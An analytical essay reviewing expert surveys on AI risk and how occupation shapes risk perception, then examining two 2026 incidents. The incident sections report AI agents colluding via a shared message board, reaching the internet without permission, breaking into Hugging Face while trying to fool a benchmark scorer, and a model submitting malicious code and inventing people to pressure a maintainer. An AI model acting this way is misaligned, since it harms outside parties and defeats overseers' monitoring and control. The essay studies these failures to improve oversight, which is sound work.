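Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who had studied machine learning at graduate level or worked in it for at least a year. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives each group's average on five of them. In this survey, AGI meant AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

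| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

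Safety researchers' answers differed greatly from those of the other two groups on the first three statements but were similar on the last two. Industry staff were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. All three groups tended to agree that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with averages of 4.71, 3.95 and 3.71.

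People who think catastrophic risks are overstated may still worry a great deal about AI. One respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". A former content moderator who focuses on child exploitation might agree that people exaggerate the danger of extinction, and would then look unconcerned in this table. The survey measures how seriously people take catastrophic risks, but provides little evidence of how they would rank other risks.

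### How much can seven people show?

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers came from one programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, and Field ran the survey as a fellow there.

The table probably compares 7 safety researchers, 55 academics and 14 industry staff. The paper doesn't give these counts, but we can infer them from the averages. If seven people each give a whole number from 1 to 5, their average must be a multiple of one seventh. All nine of the safety researchers' averages fit this pattern, including the 1.57 (11/7) and the 1.29 (9/7). All nine industry averages are multiples of one fourteenth, and the academic averages fit a group of 55.

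The published career-group shares support this. They are 66.3% academic, 16.3% industry, 9.3% safety and 8.1% other. These can't all be shares of 111 people, but they match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86. About 25 people presumably stopped before the career question, and one of the eight safety researchers may not have rated the statements.

With a group this small, we can almost reconstruct individual answers. The seven people's scores on the "turn off" statement add up to 9, so they must have given either five 1s and two 2s, or six 1s and one 3, which means none of them agreed with it. Their scores on the "overstated" statement add up to 11, so at most one of them agreed.

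Industry staff and safety researchers differ by 2.00 points on "overstated". Across the whole sample, answers to this statement had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.19. The gap's standard error, which is roughly how much it would typically vary between samples of this size, is therefore about 1.19 × √(1/7 + 1/14) = 0.55, and the true gap probably lies between 0.9 and 3.1 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but we can't tell whether the real difference is modest or very large.

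By the same method, the gap of 0.30 between industry staff and academics has a standard error of 0.36, so it could easily be zero. The survey therefore gives no good evidence that people in companies worry less than people in universities, which matters for claims about employers' influence.

The calculation treats the seven as a random sample of safety researchers, which they were not. Fellows on one programme may have read the same papers and discussed them with each other, so their answers are weaker evidence than those of seven unconnected researchers. People who think catastrophic risks are overstated are also unlikely to apply for an AI safety fellowship. Selection could therefore produce the whole gap, even if training, role and employer had no effect.

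The low response rate may have made the gap look smaller than it is. Field suspects that people already interested in AI safety were more likely to reply. If so, the academics and engineers who replied were more worried than their colleagues who ignored the email. Field suggests splitting the sample by career may reduce this bias, but it wouldn't help much if the least interested people are missing from every group.

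A bigger problem is that these figures are hard to apply to company safety teams. The safety researchers mostly came from a fellowship, and the industry staff could have worked on products such as recommendation software for a shop. An alignment researcher at OpenAI might resemble either group.

### Do people worry more once they know the arguments?

Many of the respondents didn't know the vocabulary of alignment research. Field found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the term, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

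People who knew more AI safety vocabulary were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. If so, training would be one cause of the difference between groups.

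Fear may also lead to familiarity, since people who already fear dangerous AI have more reason to read about it. Either way, the relationship is weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. The few safety researchers, who knew the terms and were very worried, may account for a fair part of the correlation.

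In a small experiment within the same survey, Field avoided the selection problem by randomly assigning each person one of four short texts. Three warned about AI or other dangerous technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction. People rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

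This is modest evidence that a single good argument doesn't turn a sceptic into a safety researcher. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a doctorate or ten years in a security team, because the reading took under five minutes. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the survey could have missed a small effect.

### Researchers from different fields

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, come closer to a fair comparison of disciplines because everyone they surveyed already worked on AI safety or ethics. Their 93 respondents included 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers (who study how people and technology affect each other), 25 people in governance and 10 in philosophy or ethical theory.

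All of them rated the same four scenarios:

- programmers lose their skills because they rely on AI assistants
- some languages disappear because AI works better in English
- biased AI tools affect decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring
- an AI system with the wrong goals causes human extinction or a permanent loss of control

Bo and colleagues found no significant difference between research areas in how large people thought these risks were, even though biased decisions are a central topic in AI ethics and extinction is a central topic in AI safety. Overall, respondents considered biased decisions and extinction riskier than lost skills and lost languages.

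The groups did differ on whether the harms had already begun. On a five-point scale, governance researchers gave the four scenarios an average of 2.58, compared with 2.12 from sociotechnical researchers and 2.02 from technical researchers. Bo and colleagues treat this difference as statistically significant, but their test probably exaggerates the certainty. It compares every rating in one group with every rating in the other. With 32 technical and 25 governance researchers, there are only 800 pairs of people, so the test statistic can't exceed 800 if each person is counted once. The published figure is 4,554, so they must have counted each person's four ratings as if they came from four people.

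In tests of individual scenarios, only one pair of research areas differed clearly. Governance researchers were more likely than technical researchers to think AI was already reducing the number of languages (2.48 versus 1.60).

The agreement about the size of the risks could also be partly due to small samples. If these ratings varied about as much as those in Field's survey, a comparison of 32 technical with 26 sociotechnical researchers would have a good chance of detecting a gap on any one scenario only if it was roughly 0.9 points or more. A gap as large as the one between Field's safety researchers and academics would probably have shown up, but a gap of half a point might have been missed.

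The two surveys are compatible. Field mostly compared people who had chosen to work on AI safety with people who hadn't, while Bo and colleagues compared disciplines among people who had all chosen to work on AI's harms. Outlook may therefore differ much more by whether people chose this kind of work than by their discipline. This reading is tentative because both surveys were small and they asked different questions. Bo and colleagues also recruited mainly from a multidisciplinary conference on safe and ethical AI, where people may be unusually willing to take one another's concerns seriously, and only seven of their respondents worked in industry.

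Disciplines differed more clearly over methods. For each scenario, respondents rated the usefulness of studies that involve people, such as testing a new feature with users, and of methods that don't, such as an automated benchmark. For serious harms that were already happening, sociotechnical researchers rated the studies involving people an average of 0.74 points higher than the other methods. Technical researchers also preferred them, but by about 0.42 points. A technical and a sociotechnical researcher could agree that biased hiring is a serious problem and still disagree about whether to measure it with invented CVs or by watching recruiters at work.

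Training may not be the main reason for this. Bo and colleagues also interviewed 17 researchers, one of whom estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another dropped a planned $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant. Status also mattered to a theoretical researcher, who avoided studies of people for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. These researchers' preferences might change if a company hired them and gave them money, time and respect for such studies.

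### When specialists rate their own subjects

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 of the experts completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

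For each of 24 risks, participants estimated the probability of five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new safety measures, participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

The highest-ranked risks were nearly tied in severity. Dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all averaged 3.49 out of 5, followed by concentration of power at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. Saeri and colleagues say the probabilities summarize what experts believe and caution against treating them as real-world frequencies.

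Participants rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, but all of them could choose three of the 24 risks as their top concerns. The risk of overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on AI, ranked 20th for severity but 8th among top concerns.

The two rankings can't show whether specialists in overreliance are less worried about it than outsiders are, because they differ in both the people and the question. Only the 111 participants who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity, while everyone could name it as a concern. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and privacy, but not loneliness or dependence. Someone who expects chatbots to make 50 million people slightly more isolated would have struggled to express that. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may be weighing concerns the scale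 doesn't fully capture.

The general public also ranks dependence highly when asked about its fears. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 56% of nearly 52,000 Americans feared "cognitive dependency" on AI, second only to the 64% who feared job losses. Cognitive dependency isn't quite the same as overreliance, so this comparison is only suggestive.

A better test would compare the top concerns of those 111 participants with the choices of the other 161, because both groups would at least be answering the same question.

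The whole severity ranking has a similar weakness, because a different panel judged each risk. Only 34 participants claimed expertise in environmental harm, but the average estimated chance of an environmental catastrophe was still 12% if governments and companies take sensible precautions, the same as for weapons and cyberattacks. The environmental specialists may know something the others don't, or they may have specialised in the subject because it worried them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially concerned about their own areas.

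Claimed expertise is also a poor guide to a participant's occupation. On average, participants claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks. A lawyer who advises on data breaches and a penetration tester could both tick "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", and both might also tick privacy, fraud and governance failure.

The study provides even less evidence about frontier companies. Only 9 of the 227 participants who named a type of employer worked at one, compared with 102 at universities. One different answer among those nine would change the share of frontier staff who named a given risk by 11 percentage points.

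The contents list of the study's supplement shows no breakdown of ratings by occupation. Saeri and colleagues have put their data online, so other researchers could compare ratings from university and company staff if the files link each answer to an employer. They should start with the first round, before participants had seen one another's answers, because differences between occupations could shrink in later rounds as participants read one another's reasons. Comparing current employers would still not show what work participants did before.

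*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) also asked specialists to rate mainly their own subjects, but these were research areas rather than risks. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 responded. They scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and on tractability, meaning how much progress an extra $10 million could bring in two years. O'Brien and colleagues then ranked the areas by "promise", the product of the two average scores.

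| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 to 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Protecting model weights and keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 | 4 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |

Raters considered the two security areas at the bottom of this table about as important as the two at the top. They gave them low scores for promise because they doubted that $10 million would achieve much. The same is true of supply-chain security and isolated computing environments. A funder who read only the ranking could conclude that AI experts care little about security, when the raters may have meant that it needs a bigger budget.

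We can't tell from the ratings whether alignment researchers agree with security specialists about this, because people mostly rated what they knew, and three or four raters are too few to split into groups. Of the 43 who described their background, 84% chose either machine learning or computer science and engineering, and the second category could easily include security workers. O'Brien and colleagues also deliberately left out policy and social research, so a trust and safety specialist who filled in the survey would have found few of their usual problems on the list.

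### Anthropic's staff and the American public

The biggest survey of company staff is Anthropic's survey of its own employees. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the employees' expectations with those of American adults. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults answered mostly the same questions in August 2026.

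| Answer | Anthropic staff | American public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% of people who use AI at work |

The samples are large enough that, if both were random, the margin of error on the 52-point gap about Nobel-level discoveries would be only about 2 points. The causes of the gap are as hard to separate as they are in Field's survey. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and once there they use AI constantly, hear about unreleased models, and may own shares that will gain value if progress is rapid.

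Some of the gap also comes from differences in jobs rather than opinions. A programmer and a nurse could agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still give different answers about how much of their own work it could take over. Comparing Anthropic's programmers with programmers at a bank would be fairer.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI can do today. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment across the economy. Sacher and colleagues therefore attribute the disagreement mainly to different beliefs about what AI will be able to do, rather than about how automation affects employment.

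Expectations about AI progress could similarly affect how people see risk. Two former penetration testers may have the same training, but if only one expects AI to make Nobel-level discoveries by 2030, that person has more reason to worry about someone stealing the model. If machine learning researchers at a company expect faster progress than its trust and safety staff do, they might rank catastrophic risks higher for that reason alone. A survey of occupations would also need to ask what capabilities respondents expect, or researchers could mistake a difference in forecasts for a difference in professional culture.

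The main published findings concern capabilities, work and productivity, so they don't show which risks Anthropic's employees consider most important. They also describe staff in general, without separate results for the safety teams.

### The survey that nobody seems to have published

None of these surveys covers both the previous work of company safety staff and the risks that worry them most. Companies already know their employees' work histories, so they may have asked them about risks privately, but no results appear to be public.

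This survey wouldn't be expensive to run. Anthropic could have added two questions to its August survey: "What was your main occupation before you worked in AI?" and "Which of these risks should the company spend more on?" If several companies took part, there would be just enough respondents for the results to be useful. Suppose 60 former security workers and 100 former machine learning researchers answered, and 60% of the security workers and 40% of the researchers chose theft of model weights. The margin of error on that 20-point gap would be about 16 points, so the gap would probably not be due to chance, though a 10-point gap could be.

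Privacy would be harder to manage than cost. A safety team may have only one former nuclear physicist, whose answers colleagues could recognise. The organisers would have to combine small occupations into broader groups, which would hide some of the differences they wanted to find. Staff might also hesitate to tell their employer that it was neglecting a serious risk, so a university would probably get more candid answers than a company's own research team.

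## Which risks fall between occupations, and do mixed teams catch more?

A risk can fall between occupations when no team's threat model includes it, or when each team assumes another is handling it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, weeks after staff had first seen signs of trouble. Research on other kinds of work suggests teams that mix occupations perform slightly better on average. Nobody appears to have tested whether they catch more AI risks. A team that catches one may still lack the power to act on it.

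### How a risk goes unowned

Suppose a company is measuring an unreleased agent's hacking skills in a closed test environment. The security team protects the company from outsiders, and trust and safety staff watch customers, but the agent is neither. Alignment researchers are studying the agent's goals in other experiments, and the people running the test mainly want an accurate score. The agent could attack a stranger's website even if every team did its job as written.

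Risks can also fall between people on the same team. A tester at a Chinese social media company told Ren and colleagues that he and three others each monitored a different set of keywords and discussed only their assigned keywords. No one was responsible for catching a cruel comment that used none of those words.

In other cases, people know about the risk but think someone else is handling it, like the manager in Mink's study who expected an isolated security team to protect the bank's models. Suppose three teams each have a 50% chance of checking for a hazard. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody checks is one in eight. But if their shared organisation chart makes the hazard look like another department's job, all three may skip it.

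### Placement, resources and timing

Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people, including company red teamers, outsourced testers, engineers, a product manager and university researchers. The interviewees' accounts suggest that a tester's position in an organisation can matter more than which problems the tester knows how to find.

Testing often began late, and four interviewees described tests just before release. A woman who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up said its early results fell short of the standard for Apple's App Store, which put the team under a lot of pressure. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

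Red teams also tended to be small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an online retailer thought that companies trying to catch up with the market leaders spent their scarce computing capacity on competing, and that they saw security mostly as a matter of avoiding mistakes.

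Working closely with the developers can cause a different problem. One interviewee said that testers who know how a model was trained look for faults in that training and become less creative. Another said their manager had told the team not to reuse attacks already documented online because the engineers would have fixed them, which is the kind of assumption a test should check.

Rules set by outsiders can narrow the work further. A risk management expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. The engineer at the retailer said her company would aim to be "the second least" compliant on safety, since regulators were unlikely to single it out. University researchers were more willing to take their findings to regulators.

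All 17 participants worked in China, where content rules are unusually detailed, and more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming, so their accounts may not describe a frontier company in California well. Ren and colleagues also didn't compare people by former occupation, so the study can't show that background is unimportant, though it identifies obstacles that a pentester and a psychologist would both have met in the same job.

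### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a very difficult hacking benchmark, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving one another messages in a shared software service. They then got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

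METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by OpenAI, OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing.

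Most of the evidence about who knew what comes from OpenAI itself, because METR did not examine how the company had responded. The table combines OpenAI's accounts with Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
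| 27 June | A security tool flagged odd activity, and responders traced it to an evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken control of the shared service | They took it offline and closed known weaknesses, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
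| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigated and connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports the May and June signs. These signs make the breach the best public example of one group at an AI company having a warning that another group needed. The breach is weaker evidence of a gap between occupations, because OpenAI doesn't say what kind of team made the observation in May. The responders of 27 June had also identified the message board, but the leaders of a response eight days later didn't know about it. Some of the knowledge therefore seems to have been lost among incident responders, and a better handover might have helped more than hiring people from other backgrounds.

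OpenAI also had software for monitoring models' written reasoning, which covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in the incident. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for.

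### Three descriptions of the break-in

The descriptions that follow are an illustration. OpenAI has not published its employees' views by occupation.

A security engineer might call the incident an insider breach, because the agents used legitimate access to a shared service to reach things they should not have. The engineer would want to separate the test environment from other systems, remove shared credentials and stop relying on one barrier. If the next group of agents behaved just as badly but couldn't get out, the engineer might consider the problem mostly solved.

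An alignment researcher probably wouldn't, because the same habits could reappear when a customer gives an agent real permissions. The researcher would ask why the agents carried on when they could have given up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that probing of off-limits systems had increased during an earlier training run, and that training had then reinforced it. The researcher would want to reward agents for reporting that a task is broken.

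A trust and safety analyst might see the message board as a network of abusive accounts that share tools and divide up work. The analyst would ask who had been harmed and how quickly the company had told them. Experience with such networks could have helped in May, but an analyst who monitors customers would have had no reason to look at a research system.

OpenAI's technical report has separate chapters on lessons for security and alignment, but none for trust and safety. The omission is understandable because no user caused the incident, but it may also mean that nobody asked the people who know most about coordinated abuse.

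The company's changes to its incident process deal more with responsibility than with hiring. They include clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Automated alerts now go to both researchers and security engineers, so each emergency has a small mixed team.

### The AI Security Institute's own incident

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in the same month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and agents went beyond their task in ten runs, according to its *Incident Report*, published in August. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

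AISI contained the incident much faster than OpenAI did. AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and all the runs ended within an hour. But the agents' unauthorised behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general monitoring not designed to watch the evaluation.

AISI had knowingly given the agents internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Someone was responsible for the risk, but their decision was out of date. AISI already had specialists in cyber security, alignment and red teaming, but this mix of expertise did not prompt anyone to reopen the question in time.

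In August, AISI focused on what had happened and on tighter controls, though it said it was also analysing the incident from an alignment perspective. In October, AISI (2026) called alignment an "additional dimension" of the incident. It still considered the security work essential, because a test environment should prevent harm however a model behaves.

The October work found problems that better containment would not have revealed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

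A security team could block all these attacks without learning that the model's stated reasons were unreliable. That unreliability matters to anyone who monitors models by reading their reasoning, including OpenAI's security staff. An alignment team working alone might have spent the same three months explaining the behaviour while the next evaluation ran with open internet access.

Neither explanation covers everything. AISI set up some tasks wrongly, which led the agent to believe it had no permitted way to succeed. This was an ordinary mistake in test design, but in other runs the agent misbehaved even when it had the instructions it needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day as AISI's October account, gives the developer's own analysis. It is useful to have both accounts because Anthropic has an interest in how people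 explain its model's behaviour.

### Do mixed teams do better?

The usual remedy is to put people from different occupations on one team. Suppose a product has 20 serious flaws and each tester would find 12. Two security testers who find 10 of the same flaws will find 14 between them, while a security tester and an alignment researcher who find only 6 of the same flaws will find 18. The mixed pair finds more because their findings overlap less, but this advantage disappears if the product team has time to fix only 10 flaws and would choose the same 10 either way.

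Studies of ordinary workplaces find a small benefit from mixing professional backgrounds. Bell, Villado and colleagues (2011), in *Getting Specific about Demographic Diversity Variable and Team Performance Relationships*, combined results from many earlier studies. Teams drawn from a wider range of business functions, such as engineering and marketing, performed slightly better and were slightly more creative. Teams that varied more in race or sex performed slightly worse, so results for one kind of diversity don't carry over to another.

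Researchers conventionally call a correlation of about 0.1 small. If the correlation between occupational variety and performance were 0.1, the more varied of two randomly chosen teams would perform better about 53% of the time. That advantage could still be useful to a company that makes hundreds of safety decisions a year, but nobody would notice it from a few projects.

Many of these studies compared existing teams, and successful companies may find it easier to recruit varied staff. Their measures of performance also included managers' ratings and sales. A team can score well on those for years while missing a rare disaster, so we can't learn much from this research about catching the kind of failure that OpenAI and AISI had.

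Experiments on shared information are closer to the problem at OpenAI. In a typical one, all members of a group get some of the same facts, and each also gets facts that nobody else has. The group can find the right answer only by combining them. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) reviewed 65 such studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with scattered facts were eight times less likely to find the answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. People spent much more of the discussion on facts they all already had.

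These were mostly short tasks among people who had never worked together, so an experienced response team should do better. Even so, a company that adds an alignment researcher to a security meeting can't assume the researcher will mention something nobody else there knows, and the person chairing the meeting may have to ask for it.

### Who judges a harmful reply

Some of the most detailed evidence on how people judge chatbots is about demographic groups. For the *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), large, varied groups of people rated the safety of conversations with a chatbot. In one part, more than 100 Americans rated the same 350 conversations. Later analysis found that judgements differed by combinations of characteristics such as race and gender. The chatbot was much less capable than current ones, so the dataset is now partly of historical interest.

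Small panels can miss disagreement that larger ones would show. If 20% of people consider a reply unsafe, a panel of three randomly chosen raters who decide by majority will call it unsafe only about 10% of the time. If most of that 20% belong to one ethnic group and the company recruits nobody from it, the panel will almost never call the reply unsafe.

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) is a similar study of AI-generated images. In it, 630 people from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity rated about 1,000 images. The groups disagreed about how severe the harm was, and the pattern differed from that in earlier studies of text. The raters as a whole also judged the images quite differently from experts trained in particular safety policies.

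These studies group people by demographics rather than occupation, so a penetration tester and a child safety analyst who are both 35-year-old white women would be in the same group. The comparison with trained experts is more relevant, but those experts had learned one set of policies and may have been applying them instead of giving their own opinions. The studies give companies a good reason to recruit varied raters for insults and stereotypes, where people disagree about what counts as harm. They provide almost no evidence on whether adding a former moderator to a security team would help it detect that a model had been stolen.

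### The costs of mixing

Mixed teams can be slow to act. Hambrick, Cho and Chen followed 32 American airlines in *The Influence of Top Management Team Heterogeneity on Firms' Competitive Moves* (1996). Airlines whose executives had more varied backgrounds took longer to act and to respond to rivals, and often did not respond at all. They still performed better overall, partly because they made bigger moves.

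According to METR, more than 50 agents in the Hugging Face incident found the new message board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours, whereas an airline can take a few weeks to respond to a rival's new fare. A committee drawn from four occupations would have to agree in advance on what should stop a run, because it would have little time to discuss it afterwards.

Members of a mixed team may also misunderstand one another. When an alignment researcher reports "reward hacking", they mean that a model has found an unintended way to score well. A security engineer could reasonably think the researcher is only complaining about a faulty test, when the researcher is warning that agents may attack other systems to pass the test.

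*Comparing Alternative Conceptualizations of Functional Diversity in Management Teams* (Bunderson and Sutcliffe, 2002) found that business teams at a large company shared more information when their members had each worked in several functions, and less when they were made up of specialists from different functions. If that also applies to AI companies, a pentester who has spent a year on alignment experiments might be more useful than a pentester and a researcher working side by side. But people with both kinds of experience are scarce, and they may know each subject less well.

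Specialists can also join a team without gaining influence over it. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which subject experts mostly collected data for AI projects and had little say in design. They also mention "bridging work", in which some staff help people in different roles understand one another when they assess fairness. Companies rarely reward this work, and reorganisations can break up the relationships it depends on.

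### Incentives and authority

A more sceptical view is that companies mostly know about their serious risks, and that what they do about them depends on money and on who has the power to delay a product. If so, hiring from more occupations would improve the warnings, but managers would still ignore them.

Mills (2026) provides the strongest recent support in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates told her that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. These employees had already noticed the risk, so recruiting people from a wider mix of backgrounds wouldn't solve their main problem.

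Mills doesn't name her sources or give their occupations, and two dozen people are a tiny share of two large workforces. People who are content with their company's decisions also have less reason to speak to a reporter. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and noted that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

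Background may help explain some of the complaints. Several employees told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. Better incentives might change the decision of an executive who understands a danger and releases the model anyway, but an executive who doesn't see the danger might need different advisers.

Incentives also affect outside investigators, whatever their professional background. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the investigation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR acknowledged that a company might stop inviting investigators after a bad experience, and that this had influenced some of its drafting choices, though it stands by its conclusions.

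The Hugging Face incident fits the sceptical view less well. No published evidence shows that an executive suppressed the warnings in May or June to protect profits. On-call staff looked at the activity on 27 June and advised that the run could continue, apparently because they thought it was safe enough. After the incident, OpenAI paused some training, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company accepted a costly delay once it understood the danger, although by then the public also knew about it.

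Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is now the default, whereas on 27 June staff needed a reason to stop the run. This change makes the outcome depend less on who is on call.

The rule will also stop some harmless work. Suppose 20 severe alerts arrive in a month, only one is real, and responders can dismiss 15 of the 19 false ones in time. They will pause four harmless runs as well as the dangerous one. If managers treat those four pauses as mistakes, the responders will have a reason to dismiss the next alert too quickly, whether they used to be pentesters, moderators or machine learning researchers.
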